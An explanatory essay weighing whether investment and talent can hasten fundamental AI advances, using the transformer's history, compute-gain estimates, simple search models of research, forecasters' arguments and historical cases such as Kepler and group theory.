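# Whether money and talent can speed up fundamental advances in AI

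## What counts as a fundamental advance, and what money can buy

Artificial intelligence has improved since about 2010 because developers have trained their systems with far more computation and researchers have found methods that get more out of it. Most of those methods refined something that already worked. A few were fundamental advances, meaning new concepts, learning methods or network designs that gave other researchers something new to build on. The design underlying today's language models is one example. Companies and investors now spend enormous sums on AI, and many forecasters assume that this spending will bring the missing ideas sooner. That assumption is hard to check, partly because people use "speeding up" to mean several different things.

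### Networks, attention and the transformer

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a computer runs the formula on examples, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The architecture, which people choose before training starts, is the set of computations the network performs and the way its parts connect. Most architectures arrange their computations in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Two networks with the same number of parameters and the same training text can differ widely in quality because their architectures differ.

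A network that processes language has to connect words that may be far apart. In "The keys that the neighbour left in the car are missing", the verb "are" depends on "keys", eight words earlier, so the network needs a way for "keys" to affect how it processes "are". Until 2017 the usual method was recurrence. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simplest version, information from early words fades after a few steps. Long short-term memory, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a second store of numbers. In its usual form it also has small trained "gates" that set, at every step, how much of the store to erase, how much to add and how much to pass on. With suitable gate settings, the store can keep information about "keys" until the network reaches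 "are".

LSTMs led language modelling for years, but they had two weaknesses. They had to fit everything they retained about the earlier text into a state of fixed size. They also had to finish step 499 before starting step 500, so they made poor use of graphics chips (GPUs), whose main strength is doing thousands of calculations at once.

Attention removes the first weakness. Each position in the text gets three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. To compute the output at "are", the network multiplies the query at "are" with the key at every available position, which gives one score per position. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one and takes the weighted average of the values. If "keys" gets a weight of 0.8, the output consists mostly of the value at "keys", however far back that word is. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017)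 writes the whole operation as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, softmax converts the scores into weights, and d is the length of each key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls.

At first researchers added attention to recurrent networks. The survey *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022) dates the first such mechanisms to 2015 and describes the work that followed as mostly modifications and new applications. Then Vaswani and colleagues, eight people working at Google, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. Their architecture, the transformer, handles all positions of a training text at once. The number of steps a layer must perform in sequence stays constant however long the text is, whereas in a recurrent layer it grows with every word. The amount of calculation in attention rises with the square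 of the text's length, but for sentences of ordinary length the transformer needed less calculation than a recurrent network and was faster. On a standard English-to-German test it beat the best earlier system by two points of BLEU, a score for closeness to human translations, with under a third of the calculation. Training took three and a half days on eight GPUs.

Most of the transformer's parts were already in the literature. "Attention Is All You Need" cites earlier uses of self-attention (attention within a single text) and takes the connections and normalization between layers from other work. Its novelty was largely in combining these parts and leaving out recurrence and convolution. Fundamental advances are hard to commission partly because they don't always need a new component.

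### Compute and the size of an improvement

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, or to test research ideas. The usual unit is the FLOP, one elementary operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Our World in Data, using a database from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, is about 940 septillion operations, some 40 million times as many as for the larger of the 2017 transformers.

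The other source of improvement is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers measure it by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed for the same result. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain score and a new one needs 25, the gain is 4. A laboratory can then save 75 units or, if the gain holds at larger scale, use all 100 to get a result for which the old method would have needed 400.

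The gain from a new method can depend on how much compute is available. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define the gain at a given level of compute as the factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed to match the old one. They trained small LSTMs and small modern transformers, and found that the transformer's gain was 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a more demanding one. At the compute levels of 2017, they estimated a gain of about 77. The same invention therefore appears to give nearly ten times as large a gain to someone with a large compute budget as to someone with a tiny one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also classes the transformer as a compute-dependent advance, with a gain that may exceed 50. The models Gundlach and colleagues trained had at most 29 million parameters, so the exact figure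 for larger budgets is extrapolated, but the gain clearly grows with compute.

Compute-equivalent gain measures the size of an improvement but does not distinguish a fundamental advance from a refinement. An earlier estimate put the total gain in language modelling between 2012 and 2023 at roughly 22,000. When Gundlach and colleagues tested individual refinements of the transformer, most gave gains below 2, and gains that should have multiplied to 21.7 came to only 7.9 when combined. One of the larger gains in their reconstruction, about 3.7, came from correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text, which involved no new architecture. A new architecture, by contrast, may show almost no gain in a small first test and still become the standard.

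### Three things that "speeding up" can mean

Speeding up research can mean raising the field's output, the number of new ideas per year. It can also mean shortening the wait for a particular missing idea, such as a good way for a model to keep learning after its release. Or it can mean cutting the time to proof, which runs from an idea's first statement to a demonstration that it works in use. Evidence about total output is little help in a forecast that depends on one specific missing idea, but it is easy to use it that way without noticing.

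The transformer shows how money can speed up the testing of an idea without speeding up its conception. Training the full-size model took eight GPUs three and a half days, or 28 GPU-days. A group with one GPU of the same kind would have waited about four weeks for each full-size attempt, and the Google team tried a great many variants. Google's hardware clearly shortened the time needed to show that the design worked. It did not speed up the earlier step, when Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the team's eight members, proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, because that step needed no GPUs. Funding fifty more LSTM groups in 2015 would have produced more papers on LSTMs, but it might not have led to Uszkoreit's proposal any sooner.

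Doubling research output may halve the wait for a particular advance, shorten it by less, or leave it unchanged, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the field produces 1,000 new ideas a year and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the missing one. The expected wait is five years, and doubling output cuts it to two and a half. Now suppose nobody can have the missing idea until a precursor arrives in four years, perhaps a cheaper chip or a result in another field, and that nothing can speed up the precursor. The expected wait is then nine years at the old output and six and a half at the new one, so doubling output saves 28% instead of half. If all the additional researchers work on established topics, where they have no chance of finding the missing idea, the wait stays at nine years even though the number of papers doubles. Much of the disagreement about money and ideas is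 about which of these cases AI resembles.

Developers can also improve a model by spending more on an existing method, without any new idea. The returns are fairly predictable, and they diminish. An older report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave an example, though today's models have long surpassed its figures. Raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to about 75%, and spending $1 billion would have raised it to only about 80%. Users had already exceeded those rates by finding cleverer ways to apply existing models.

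### What the money buys, and how much of it there is

Research money has always paid for researchers and their time. A researcher with a salaried post and no teaching, administration or grant applications has more time to work on a problem that may lead nowhere. Money also buys data, which can be licensed, written to order or generated by other models, though the first transformers were trained on a standard public set of translation data.

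Spending on compute has grown far out of proportion to other spending, and only part of it goes into the models that companies release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which the final training runs of released models took only 9.6%. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Experiment compute, the part a laboratory spends on testing ideas, is therefore a substantial expense. The published figures do not show how much of it tests fundamental ideas, because they do not separate runs that tune next quarter's product from runs that try an untested architecture.

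Money can now also buy research labour from AI agents. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at list prices, and that its research organization ran 3.1 workdays of agents for every workday of human labour. The agents wrote code, ran and monitored experiments and fixed faults. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output, and people still chose the research priorities. The workday figure is based on running time, which is a loose measure of work done. Even so, a laboratory can now add research labour without hiring anybody, on a scale that no earlier research programme could.

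Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026, with 980 million shares priced at $83 each. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, put the proceeds at $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The company itself sold about 956 million of the shares, which works out at some $79 billion before fees. Under contracts it has already signed, it must pay $900 billion for infrastructure and computing power over the coming years, and $70 billion of that is due within twelve months. Its proceeds from the offering therefore cover little more than the first year of those commitments.

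According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel (2026), who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the whole industry's capital expenditure this year at a little over $1 trillion, with about a third of the new compute going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. These totals include both the chips used to answer customers' questions and those used to test new architectures, without separating them.

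People hold three views on how such spending affects fundamental advances. The first is that a larger number of capable people with more resources will try more things, so they will find the missing ideas sooner. The second is that new concepts arrive when the groundwork is there and someone happens to see a problem differently, and extra money mostly produces more work on existing ideas. The third is that growth in computing power determines when an idea becomes testable and useful, and the number of researchers makes little difference.

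## The case that money and talent bring big ideas sooner

The view that money and people bring the missing ideas sooner rests on four empirical claims. The first is that researchers find new ideas by searching for them, and the second is that more researchers try more things. The third is that once a field recognizes what is holding it back, funders send people from every relevant discipline to work on it. The fourth is that a team in AI can test an idea in days or weeks, so a large search need not be slow.

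### Counting effort instead of years

Fast-growing investment could bring the next big idea in AI sooner than many people expect from the long waits for earlier ones. In 2025, users of LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and reasoning, debated a post titled *10 year timelines remain unlikely despite DeepSeek and o3*. Its thesis was that language models generate thoughts well but lack a comparable ability to assess them. One participant offered a "snappy" estimate of when that ability might arrive, without endorsing it. AI research began in 1956 and took 61 years to produce the transformer, so an equivalent insight might take about 61 more. Another participant replied that "Calendar time is not the primary metric, when effort is scaling this fast," and expected investors to put as much into AI within a couple of years as the field had received in its whole history. If so, a few years could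 now include as much research effort as the previous 61.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on forecasting AI, had made a more general version of the argument in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. If nobody knows how much computation AI will take, a forecaster can spread the probability evenly over the remaining tenfold increases in compute. The chance of success in a given year then depends on how many of those increases the field gets through that year. Shulman said that a little more than half of the growth in training compute to date, counted in tenfold increases, happened between 1952 and 2010, and that the rest came after 2010, about four times as fast. He therefore called the present "a period with a very elevated chance of AI per year".

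Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) applied similar reasoning to people. It forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. It treats each step in AI research so far as a trial that could have produced AGI but did not. The central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% with one trial per calendar year, and 8% with one trial for every 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years. These figures are too old to serve as forecasts, but comparing them shows how much the estimate depends on whether trials are counted by time or by research effort. Davidson assumed that AI research was growing by 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole, which means roughly two and a half times as many trials each year. The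 chance only doubled, because the same growth also increases the number of trials that have already failed. With growth of 21% a year, the chance reached 11%.

Davidson counts percentage rises in researcher-years as trials because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI requires. Going from 100,000 researcher-years to 200,000 therefore counts the same as going from 10,000 to 20,000. A field that grows at a steady rate gets the same number of trials each year, and only unusually fast growth brings the expected date closer. The LessWrong commenter was right that calendar time is a poor measure, but on Davidson's assumptions, measuring effort instead changes the forecast by a factor of two or three.

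The fullest recent statement of the case is Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Alexander starts from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the probability of something that has lasted t years lasting at least r more is t/(t + r). The transformer is nine years old. If nothing as important has followed it, then under the rule there is an even chance that the wait will last at least another nine years, and a one in four chance that it will end within three. Alexander accepts that ideas may get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, but argues that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. Because the number of AI researchers has grown at a pace unprecedented in science, Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than the rule implies.

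The landmarks Alexander lists are weak evidence that big ideas are arriving faster. Modern deep learning came in 2010, 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, and the gaps since then are seven, five and two years. But the later entries include training language models on human feedback and having them reason in steps, which are smaller changes than deep learning. A list drawn up in 2026 will also tend to include more from recent years.

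### How the wait depends on the number of teams

In a simple model of the search argument, having ten times as many teams cuts the average wait for a big idea to a tenth. Suppose that each independent team has a 2% chance per year of finding the missing idea. Ten teams would then take about five years on average to find it, and a hundred teams would take about six months.

If there is also a four-year delay that nobody can shorten, like the wait for a precursor in the earlier example, the average wait becomes 9 years for ten teams and 4.5 years for a hundred. Having ten times as many teams then only halves the wait, and no number of teams can bring it below four years. The average wait is D + 1/(Np), where D is the fixed delay, N is the number of teams and p is each team's chance per year.

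Computer scientists use the same formula for programs that search at random. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, considered many copies of such a program running at once until the first one finds a solution. In one of their examples, every copy needs at least 100 units of time, plus 1,000 more on average, so the search can never become more than 11 times as fast, no matter how many processors are used. Their predictions agreed very well with real runs on up to 100 processor cores and differed by about 20% on up to 256. *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024) points out that the proof that n processors give an n-fold speed-up covers only searches with no minimum time and a constant chance of success throughout.

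Each copy of these programs starts from its own random point, so we can't infer from one copy's failure where the others are searching. Research teams, by contrast, read the same papers, train under the same professors and often share the same assumptions about what will work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a mistaken assumption keeps every team from considering the missing idea, and that the field would then take ten years to drop that assumption, however many teams there are. This would add five years to the average wait.

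| Teams | Search alone | With 4 fixed years | With 4 fixed years and a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 9 years | 14 years |
| 100 | 6 months | 4.5 years | 9.5 years |
| 1,000 | 18 days | 4.05 years | 9.05 years |

Going from ten teams to a hundred now shortens the wait by about a third, but going from a hundred to a thousand barely shortens it further. These averages combine two very different situations, because in half of all cases everybody is looking in the wrong place. The chance of having the idea within five years therefore stays below 50% however many teams there are, though it rises from 9% with ten teams to 43% with a hundred.

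A funder who suspects a blind spot can have ten of the hundred teams work outside the shared assumption. Suppose each of the ten has the usual 2% chance per year of finding the idea if it lies there. The average wait then falls from 9.5 years to about 6.5. This costs nothing extra and shortens the wait far more than adding 900 teams that think like the first hundred.

The numbers in this example are all invented, and some would be hard to measure. Historians can estimate how long past fields held on to a wrong assumption, but nobody can observe how large a field's current blind spot is, because a researcher who could see it would not have it.

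### Whether research is a search, and whether newcomers look elsewhere

*Views on when AGI comes*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, responds to Shulman that his reasoning is valid only if every necessary input is growing. Compute is growing fast, but the essay suggests that the number of "great natural philosophers" thinking about intelligence may not be. These are people who might come up with ideas as basic as gradient descent or universal computation. The essay adds that many new AI researchers "are correlated with each other" and work on scaling up, applying or varying existing ideas. In the model's terms, this means N has grown much less than the number of researchers, because most newcomers either have almost no chance of finding the idea or duplicate someone else's chance.

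Shulman had already conceded part of this in the interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he agreed that some researchers contribute more than ten times as much as the average employee. But the best researchers depend on others to write code, build computing clusters and run experiments, and get more done when they can delegate this work. A defender of the search argument can add that nobody knows in advance who the exceptional people are. If one newcomer in a thousand has the ability, a field that takes in 100,000 people gets a hundred of them. This reasoning holds only if people attracted by high salaries are as likely to be exceptional as earlier arrivals, and if somebody then pays them to work on unusual problems.

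The essay also argues that "sequential progress can barely be sped up with more bodies", because one insight often has to come before the next. This holds only if some of the time between insights can't be shortened by adding people. Suppose AGI takes three insights in a fixed order, and ten teams need five years on average to find each, for a total of 15 years. With a hundred teams, each search takes six months and the total is a year and a half, so the fixed order alone doesn't reduce the benefit of adding teams. But if the field also needs a year to absorb each insight before anyone can use it, the totals are 18 years and 4.5, and ten times as many teams gives only a fourfold speed-up. The objection gets stronger the longer people take to understand an idea well enough to build on it.

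Records of past research can test both premises. If new ideas come from many researchers searching and some finding them by chance, several groups should often arrive at the same idea at about the same time, which historians call multiple discovery. If more researchers try more things, the variety of approaches should grow with the number of people, even if each additional researcher adds less than the one before. If the number of papers rises while their subjects become more alike, the search is getting bigger without covering much new ground.

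The number of searchers may soon no longer depend on the number of people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to compress a great deal of progress into a single year. In the model, this would be a huge increase in N. The increase would not shorten the fixed delay, and it would remove a shared blind spot only if the AI systems did not inherit the assumptions of the researchers who trained them.

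### Sending people to a recognized bottleneck

The third premise is that money will go where it is needed. The LessWrong commenter who dismissed calendar time thought that if researchers identified one missing piece as the main obstacle to AGI, companies would pay for "an army of researchers" from any discipline that might help, from mathematics and neurobiology to philosophy. Investors would hardly mind if most of the effort were wasted, because they would be hoping for a return of "many multiples of the current total world economy". Another participant in the discussion of *10 year timelines remain unlikely despite DeepSeek and o3* thought it very implausible that the missing ability would be so much harder than the others that AI companies would need a decade to develop it.

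*If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change*, a 2025 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether a crash should change people's expectations about AGI. One participant made a similar argument about capital, saying that if something like current technology can produce AGI at all, "all the incentives and resources are in place to find the appropriate architectures". The person who started the thread asked whether fundamental research really had more funding than in 2020, since most of the capital seemed to go into data centres and work that companies could quickly turn into products. The reply was that if someone in or near the large laboratories has a good idea for building AGI, "the money is there".

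That reply supports a narrower claim than the original, since it concerns only ideas that somebody has already had. The thread's author also doubted the narrower claim, citing two researchers. Andrej Karpathy reportedly wanted to do fundamental research when he returned to OpenAI but found that the company wanted product work, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, has said that money for basic research is hard to get. The other side pointed to Google DeepMind's thousands of papers, which include fundamental science and AI theory. Both sides argued from anecdotes and impressions, and the thread's author called the matter an open question. Budgets that separated exploratory research from product work would do much to settle it.

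Funders also need to know which bottleneck to work on. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* lists what people have proposed as the one missing piece, including memory, self-play, continual learning, sparsity and learning over long time horizons. Even a correct name may not help much. In self-play, a system improves by competing against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to master board games. According to the essay, the self-play of children and of evolution contains much more structure than this. A company can hire 500 people to work on "continual learning" even though nobody yet knows what a full solution would look like.

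Alexander answers on Astral Codex Ten that the laboratories already have a stock of alternative proposals. If language models stop improving with scale, Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while the companies try them out. This also suggests a reply to the problem of the blind spot. Researchers drop a mistaken assumption when it visibly fails, and heavy spending on the standard approach may make it fail sooner. But Alexander also thinks that the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while the existing one still brings results. If so, people and money will move to other approaches only after progress has stalled, and until then the spending mostly expands the search in the area that everybody is already searching.

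Researchers can test fairly directly whether money and talent bring big ideas sooner. For past bottlenecks that a field had clearly recognized, they can compare budgets and staff numbers before and after the recognition and measure how long the solution took. Counting only solved bottlenecks would make funders look more effective than they are.

### Testing an idea in days

Machine learning, Shulman said in the same interview, has been "quite an experimental field" where people learn an enormous amount by trying things. Even the first full-size transformer took only days to train. Faster tests raise a team's yearly chance of success by letting it try more proposals, but the size of the effect depends on how the team divides its time between thinking and testing. If each test takes two weeks, making tests instant would allow eight times as many proposals when each takes two days to think up,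 but only a fifth more when each takes ten weeks.

Quick tests are usually small, which can make them misleading. When Patel raised the example of a $10 million trial run in the interview, Shulman agreed that experiments on very large models are expensive and expected researchers to rely more on small networks and small problems. Such tests would have understated the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grew with compute.

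A laboratory with enough money can get around this problem by testing an idea at several sizes and seeing whether its advantage grows. Alexander argues that proving an idea at large scale should now take less time too. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product built on it, and most of that time went into scaling up. A company that wanted to bet on a new paradigm today would already own the computers. Developers could check whether small experiments predict how methods rank at full scale by running them on methods whose full-scale results are already known.

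Coding agents are making experiments even easier to run. The language-model researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI systems to become superhuman at engineering large training clusters within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier to run but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". He also thinks good ideas may become much more valuable than good execution. If so, thinking of something worth testing will take up a growing share of the wait for big ideas, and making experiments easier will do less and less to shorten that wait.

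## The case that big ideas cannot be hurried

If most of the wait for a big idea is spent thinking of something worth testing, the value of research money depends on whether it can shorten that thinking. On the second view it mostly can't, because nobody can say in advance what is missing and aim effort at it. The work depends on a few people's judgement and on years of private thought, and each step has to wait for the one before. Even after someone states the right concept, others may take decades to see that it is right. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson and the mathematician Terence Tao have each supported parts of this case, but none holds all of it. Sutskever has raised billions of dollars to look for new ideas, which suggests he thinks money helps.

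### An age of research and an age of scaling

Sutskever was one of the three creators of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. He later co-founded OpenAI and then, in 2024, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company that does research and sells nothing. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. At first, people tinkered and followed up whatever looked interesting. Then they learned that one recipe, a large neural network trained on a great deal of text, gave better results whenever they increased all the ingredients. Companies liked this because they knew they would get something for their money, whereas a company that invests in research can only tell its researchers to come up with something.

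Sutskever concluded that the field was going back to research, "just with big computers". The supply of training text is finite, and he did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what the models can do. He thought they still generalized far worse than people, who learn more reliably from far fewer examples. He also thought that the success of scaling had made ideas scarcer, because everyone started doing the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas". If so, money can delay new ideas by making scaling too profitable to leave.

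Three days later, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The improvements have come, and AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. We can't tell from this whether anything is still missing, because a system can get much better at many things without acquiring one particular ability. The division into ages is also rough, since one of Sutskever's examples of an idea that needed relatively little compute, OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, dates from 2024, late in the age of scaling.

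Sutskever's other examples were AlexNet, which ran on two GPUs, and the transformer, for which no single experiment used more than 64 GPUs, or about two of today's chips by his estimate. Patel objected that the transformer had become the standard only because people kept validating it with more compute, and asked how SSI would tell which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever accepted the point about the transformer, but said that SSI's rivals spent much of their money on serving customers and building product features, so the gap in research compute was smaller than it looked. He also said that nobody needs the largest computers to show that a different approach works.

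Eight months later, in July 2026, NVIDIA announced a partnership with SSI after seeing some of its closely guarded research, and quoted Sutskever as saying, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up." The deal would raise SSI's compute tenfold, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) noted that the company had by then raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or paper, so outsiders can't judge whether its ideas are good. But even a laboratory founded on the belief that ideas are what is scarce expects money to matter a great deal once it has an idea worth scaling.

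### Unpredictable and unhurriable

Sutskever could say which ability the models lacked, which is much easier than describing the idea that would provide it. Any astronomer in 1600 could have asked for better predictions of Mars's position, but nobody could have asked for a proof that its orbit was an ellipse without already suspecting that it was. Similarly, a research director can order "better generalization" without knowing what idea would produce it.

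Some sceptics argue that AGI requires solutions to several problems in basic research, such as continual learning and data efficiency, and that progress in basic science is hard to predict. They add that extending a trend does not help unless one knows what causes it. They conclude that AGI might be 30 or 120 years away, but is very unlikely within five or ten.

The last step doesn't follow from the others, because if nobody can estimate the wait, nobody can rule out a short one. In this argument, the number of separate problems makes an early date unlikely. Suppose there are six, each with an even chance of being solved within ten years. The chance of solving all six by then is under 2% if the solutions are independent, but 50% if one idea would solve them all. Sutskever leans towards the second possibility. People learn mathematics and programming well although evolution can hardly have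 prepared them for either, and he takes this as a sign that some general principle of learning is missing.

The argument has a more basic gap, which is that an event can be impossible to predict and still easy to make more frequent. Physicists can't predict when a particular uranium atom will decay, but doubling the amount of uranium doubles the number of decays per second. Conversely, astronomers know when Halley's comet will return, but no amount of money could bring it back sooner.

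Suppose that big ideas arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year, as in the earlier model without a fixed delay. The chance of getting at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). At a rate of 0.1, the average wait is ten years, with a one in ten chance that the idea arrives within about 13 months and a one in ten chance that it takes more than 23 years. If more effort doubles the rate, the average wait falls to five years, and those two times fall to about six months and eleven and a half years. The idea arrives sooner on average, but its date is no easier to forecast, because the later time is still about 22 times the earlier one.

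Defenders of this view can fairly reply that nobody knows whether more effort raises the rate, but that doesn't show that effort has no effect. Suppose the average wait is 10 years at the current rate. Someone who thinks doubling the effort is equally likely to double the rate or change nothing should expect it to cut the average wait to 7.5 years, which is half the reduction they would expect if the rate were certain to double. To show that extra effort achieves nothing, defenders need a positive reason, such as a precursor that has to come first or a kind of thinking that money can't buy.

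### What Kepler needed

The history of astronomy seems to offer both. In *Terence Tao* (2026), Tao retold the story of Johannes Kepler to Patel. Copernicus had put the planets on circular orbits around the sun. In the 1590s Kepler noticed that the gaps between the six known planets seemed to match the five Platonic solids (the cube is one) nested inside one another. To confirm this he needed accurate observations, and the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had the only really good set. Brahe had persuaded his government to pay for an observatory that took up an entire island, and had measured the planets there for decades, ten times as precisely as anyone before.

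The data refuted the theory of the solids, which was off by about 10%. Kepler spent years trying one repair after another before finding that the orbits are ellipses and that a planet's line to the sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. His third law, which connects the length of a planet's year with its distance from the sun, took another ten years. Kepler could not explain any of the three laws. Isaac Newton explained them in 1687, about seven decades after Kepler found the third.

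No patron could have commissioned the discovery of elliptical orbits, and hiring ten more astronomers to refine Kepler's Platonic-solid model would have been a waste. But a state did pay for Brahe's observations, at enormous expense and without knowing what anyone would find in them, and Tao considers their extra precision essential to the result. Some of the delay arose because Brahe guarded the data and shared it in small portions, until Kepler copied it without permission and had to fight Brahe's heirs over it. A patron who insisted on open access could have saved Kepler time without contributing any ideas about planets.

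Patel took the story as a reason to expect faster discovery. Kepler spent some twenty years trying out relationships, many of them absurd, and an AI system could do the same if it had data like Brahe's to check them against. Tao agreed that AI had made generating ideas almost effortless, and thought this moves the bottleneck to verification, because journals and reviewers can't assess thousands of theories a day. A funder who accepts this would spend less on people who propose ideas and more on measurements and ways to sort good ideas from bad.

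The order of the steps was harder to change. Kepler built on Copernicus, and Newton explained what Kepler had found. But as the earlier example of three insights showed, a fixed order doesn't determine how long the gaps are. The steps also don't all have to happen one after another. In *Grant Sanderson* (2026), Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, told Patel that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem links two "mountains" of theory, one about elliptic curves and one about modular forms. Mathematicians had to build both before anyone could ask the question that connects them, but different people could build them at the same time. If each takes 40 years, one group working on them in turn needs 80 years, while two groups working in parallel need 40.

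### Judgement and long thought

Sutskever told Patel that his research judgement starts from a sense of what AI ought to be like, which comes from thinking about the brain and from a liking for simplicity. This gives him a "top-down belief" that keeps him going when experiments contradict him. Few people have such beliefs and are also right. But Sutskever doubted that copies of himself would add much, "because you want people who think differently rather than the same". If a second excellent researcher who thinks differently adds a lot, then the number of people matters after all, provided that a funder can find such people.

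Long private thought now looks less necessary in mathematics than it did when Sutskever spoke. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Quanta Magazine reported that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. In August a research version of Anthropic's Claude made progress on the distribution of prime numbers. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

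Defenders can answer that solving a problem somebody else has posed is different from inventing a concept. An essay of that month, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), sorted AI's mathematical results up to then into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Much bigger results came in the autumn, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Sanderson had earlier imagined that such a proof might connect two existing fields, rest on a whole new theory, or simply be an enormously long chain of reasoning. Of these, only a new theory would be the kind of achievement defenders have in mind. Sanderson thought a system able to produce one would have effects far beyond mathematics.

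The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, raises a similar question about whether people or machines chose the approach. In September OpenAI's systems solved a famous problem about these equations that had gone unanswered for two centuries. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that rumours of an unpublished method he and a colleague had developed reached OpenAI, whose researchers then had a model complete the work. OpenAI denies having seen the method, and if it is right, its systems both chose the approach and carried it out. If Buckmaster is right, two people chose the approach and the machines carried it out very fast, which is how those who say big ideas cannot be hurried think research works.

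### A hundred years of group theory

Slow recognition may be the hardest obstacle to remove with money, because it remains after somebody has had the idea. Patel suggested to Sanderson that the "verification loop" for a mathematical concept can last a hundred years, and brought up group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, which grew out of Évariste Galois's work. Sanderson, who had once spent a year on Galois, called group theory a perfect example.

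Mathematicians had long had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree, where the highest power is x⁴, and they wanted one for the fifth. Around 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange found a new way to approach the question, by studying how expressions change when their letters are rearranged. The four letters in ab + cd can be arranged in 24 ways, but the expression takes only three different values: ab + cd, ac + bd and ad + bc. Lagrange saw that this is why an equation of the fourth degree can be reduced to one of the third. To do something similar for the fifth degree, he would have needed an expression in five letters that takes only three or four values, and there is none. Lagrange did not solve the problem, but he found that it was about symmetry.

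Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois, still a teenager, then tried to describe the symmetries among an equation's solutions rather than look for a formula. The academy in Paris rejected his papers, and he died in a duel in 1832. Joseph Liouville published his notes in 1846, and in 1870 Camille Jordan turned them into something like modern group theory. Physicists found one of the theory's most striking uses only in the twentieth century, when Murray Gell-Mann used it to predict quarks.

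A prize for settling whether the general fifth-degree equation can be solved by radicals would have gone to Abel, and Galois would have received nothing, though his idea was more fruitful. Lagrange would not have met the terms of a grant that required results within five years. Anyone who wants to fund concepts of this kind has to support people before there are results to judge, and accept that most of them will not produce ideas as important as Galois's.

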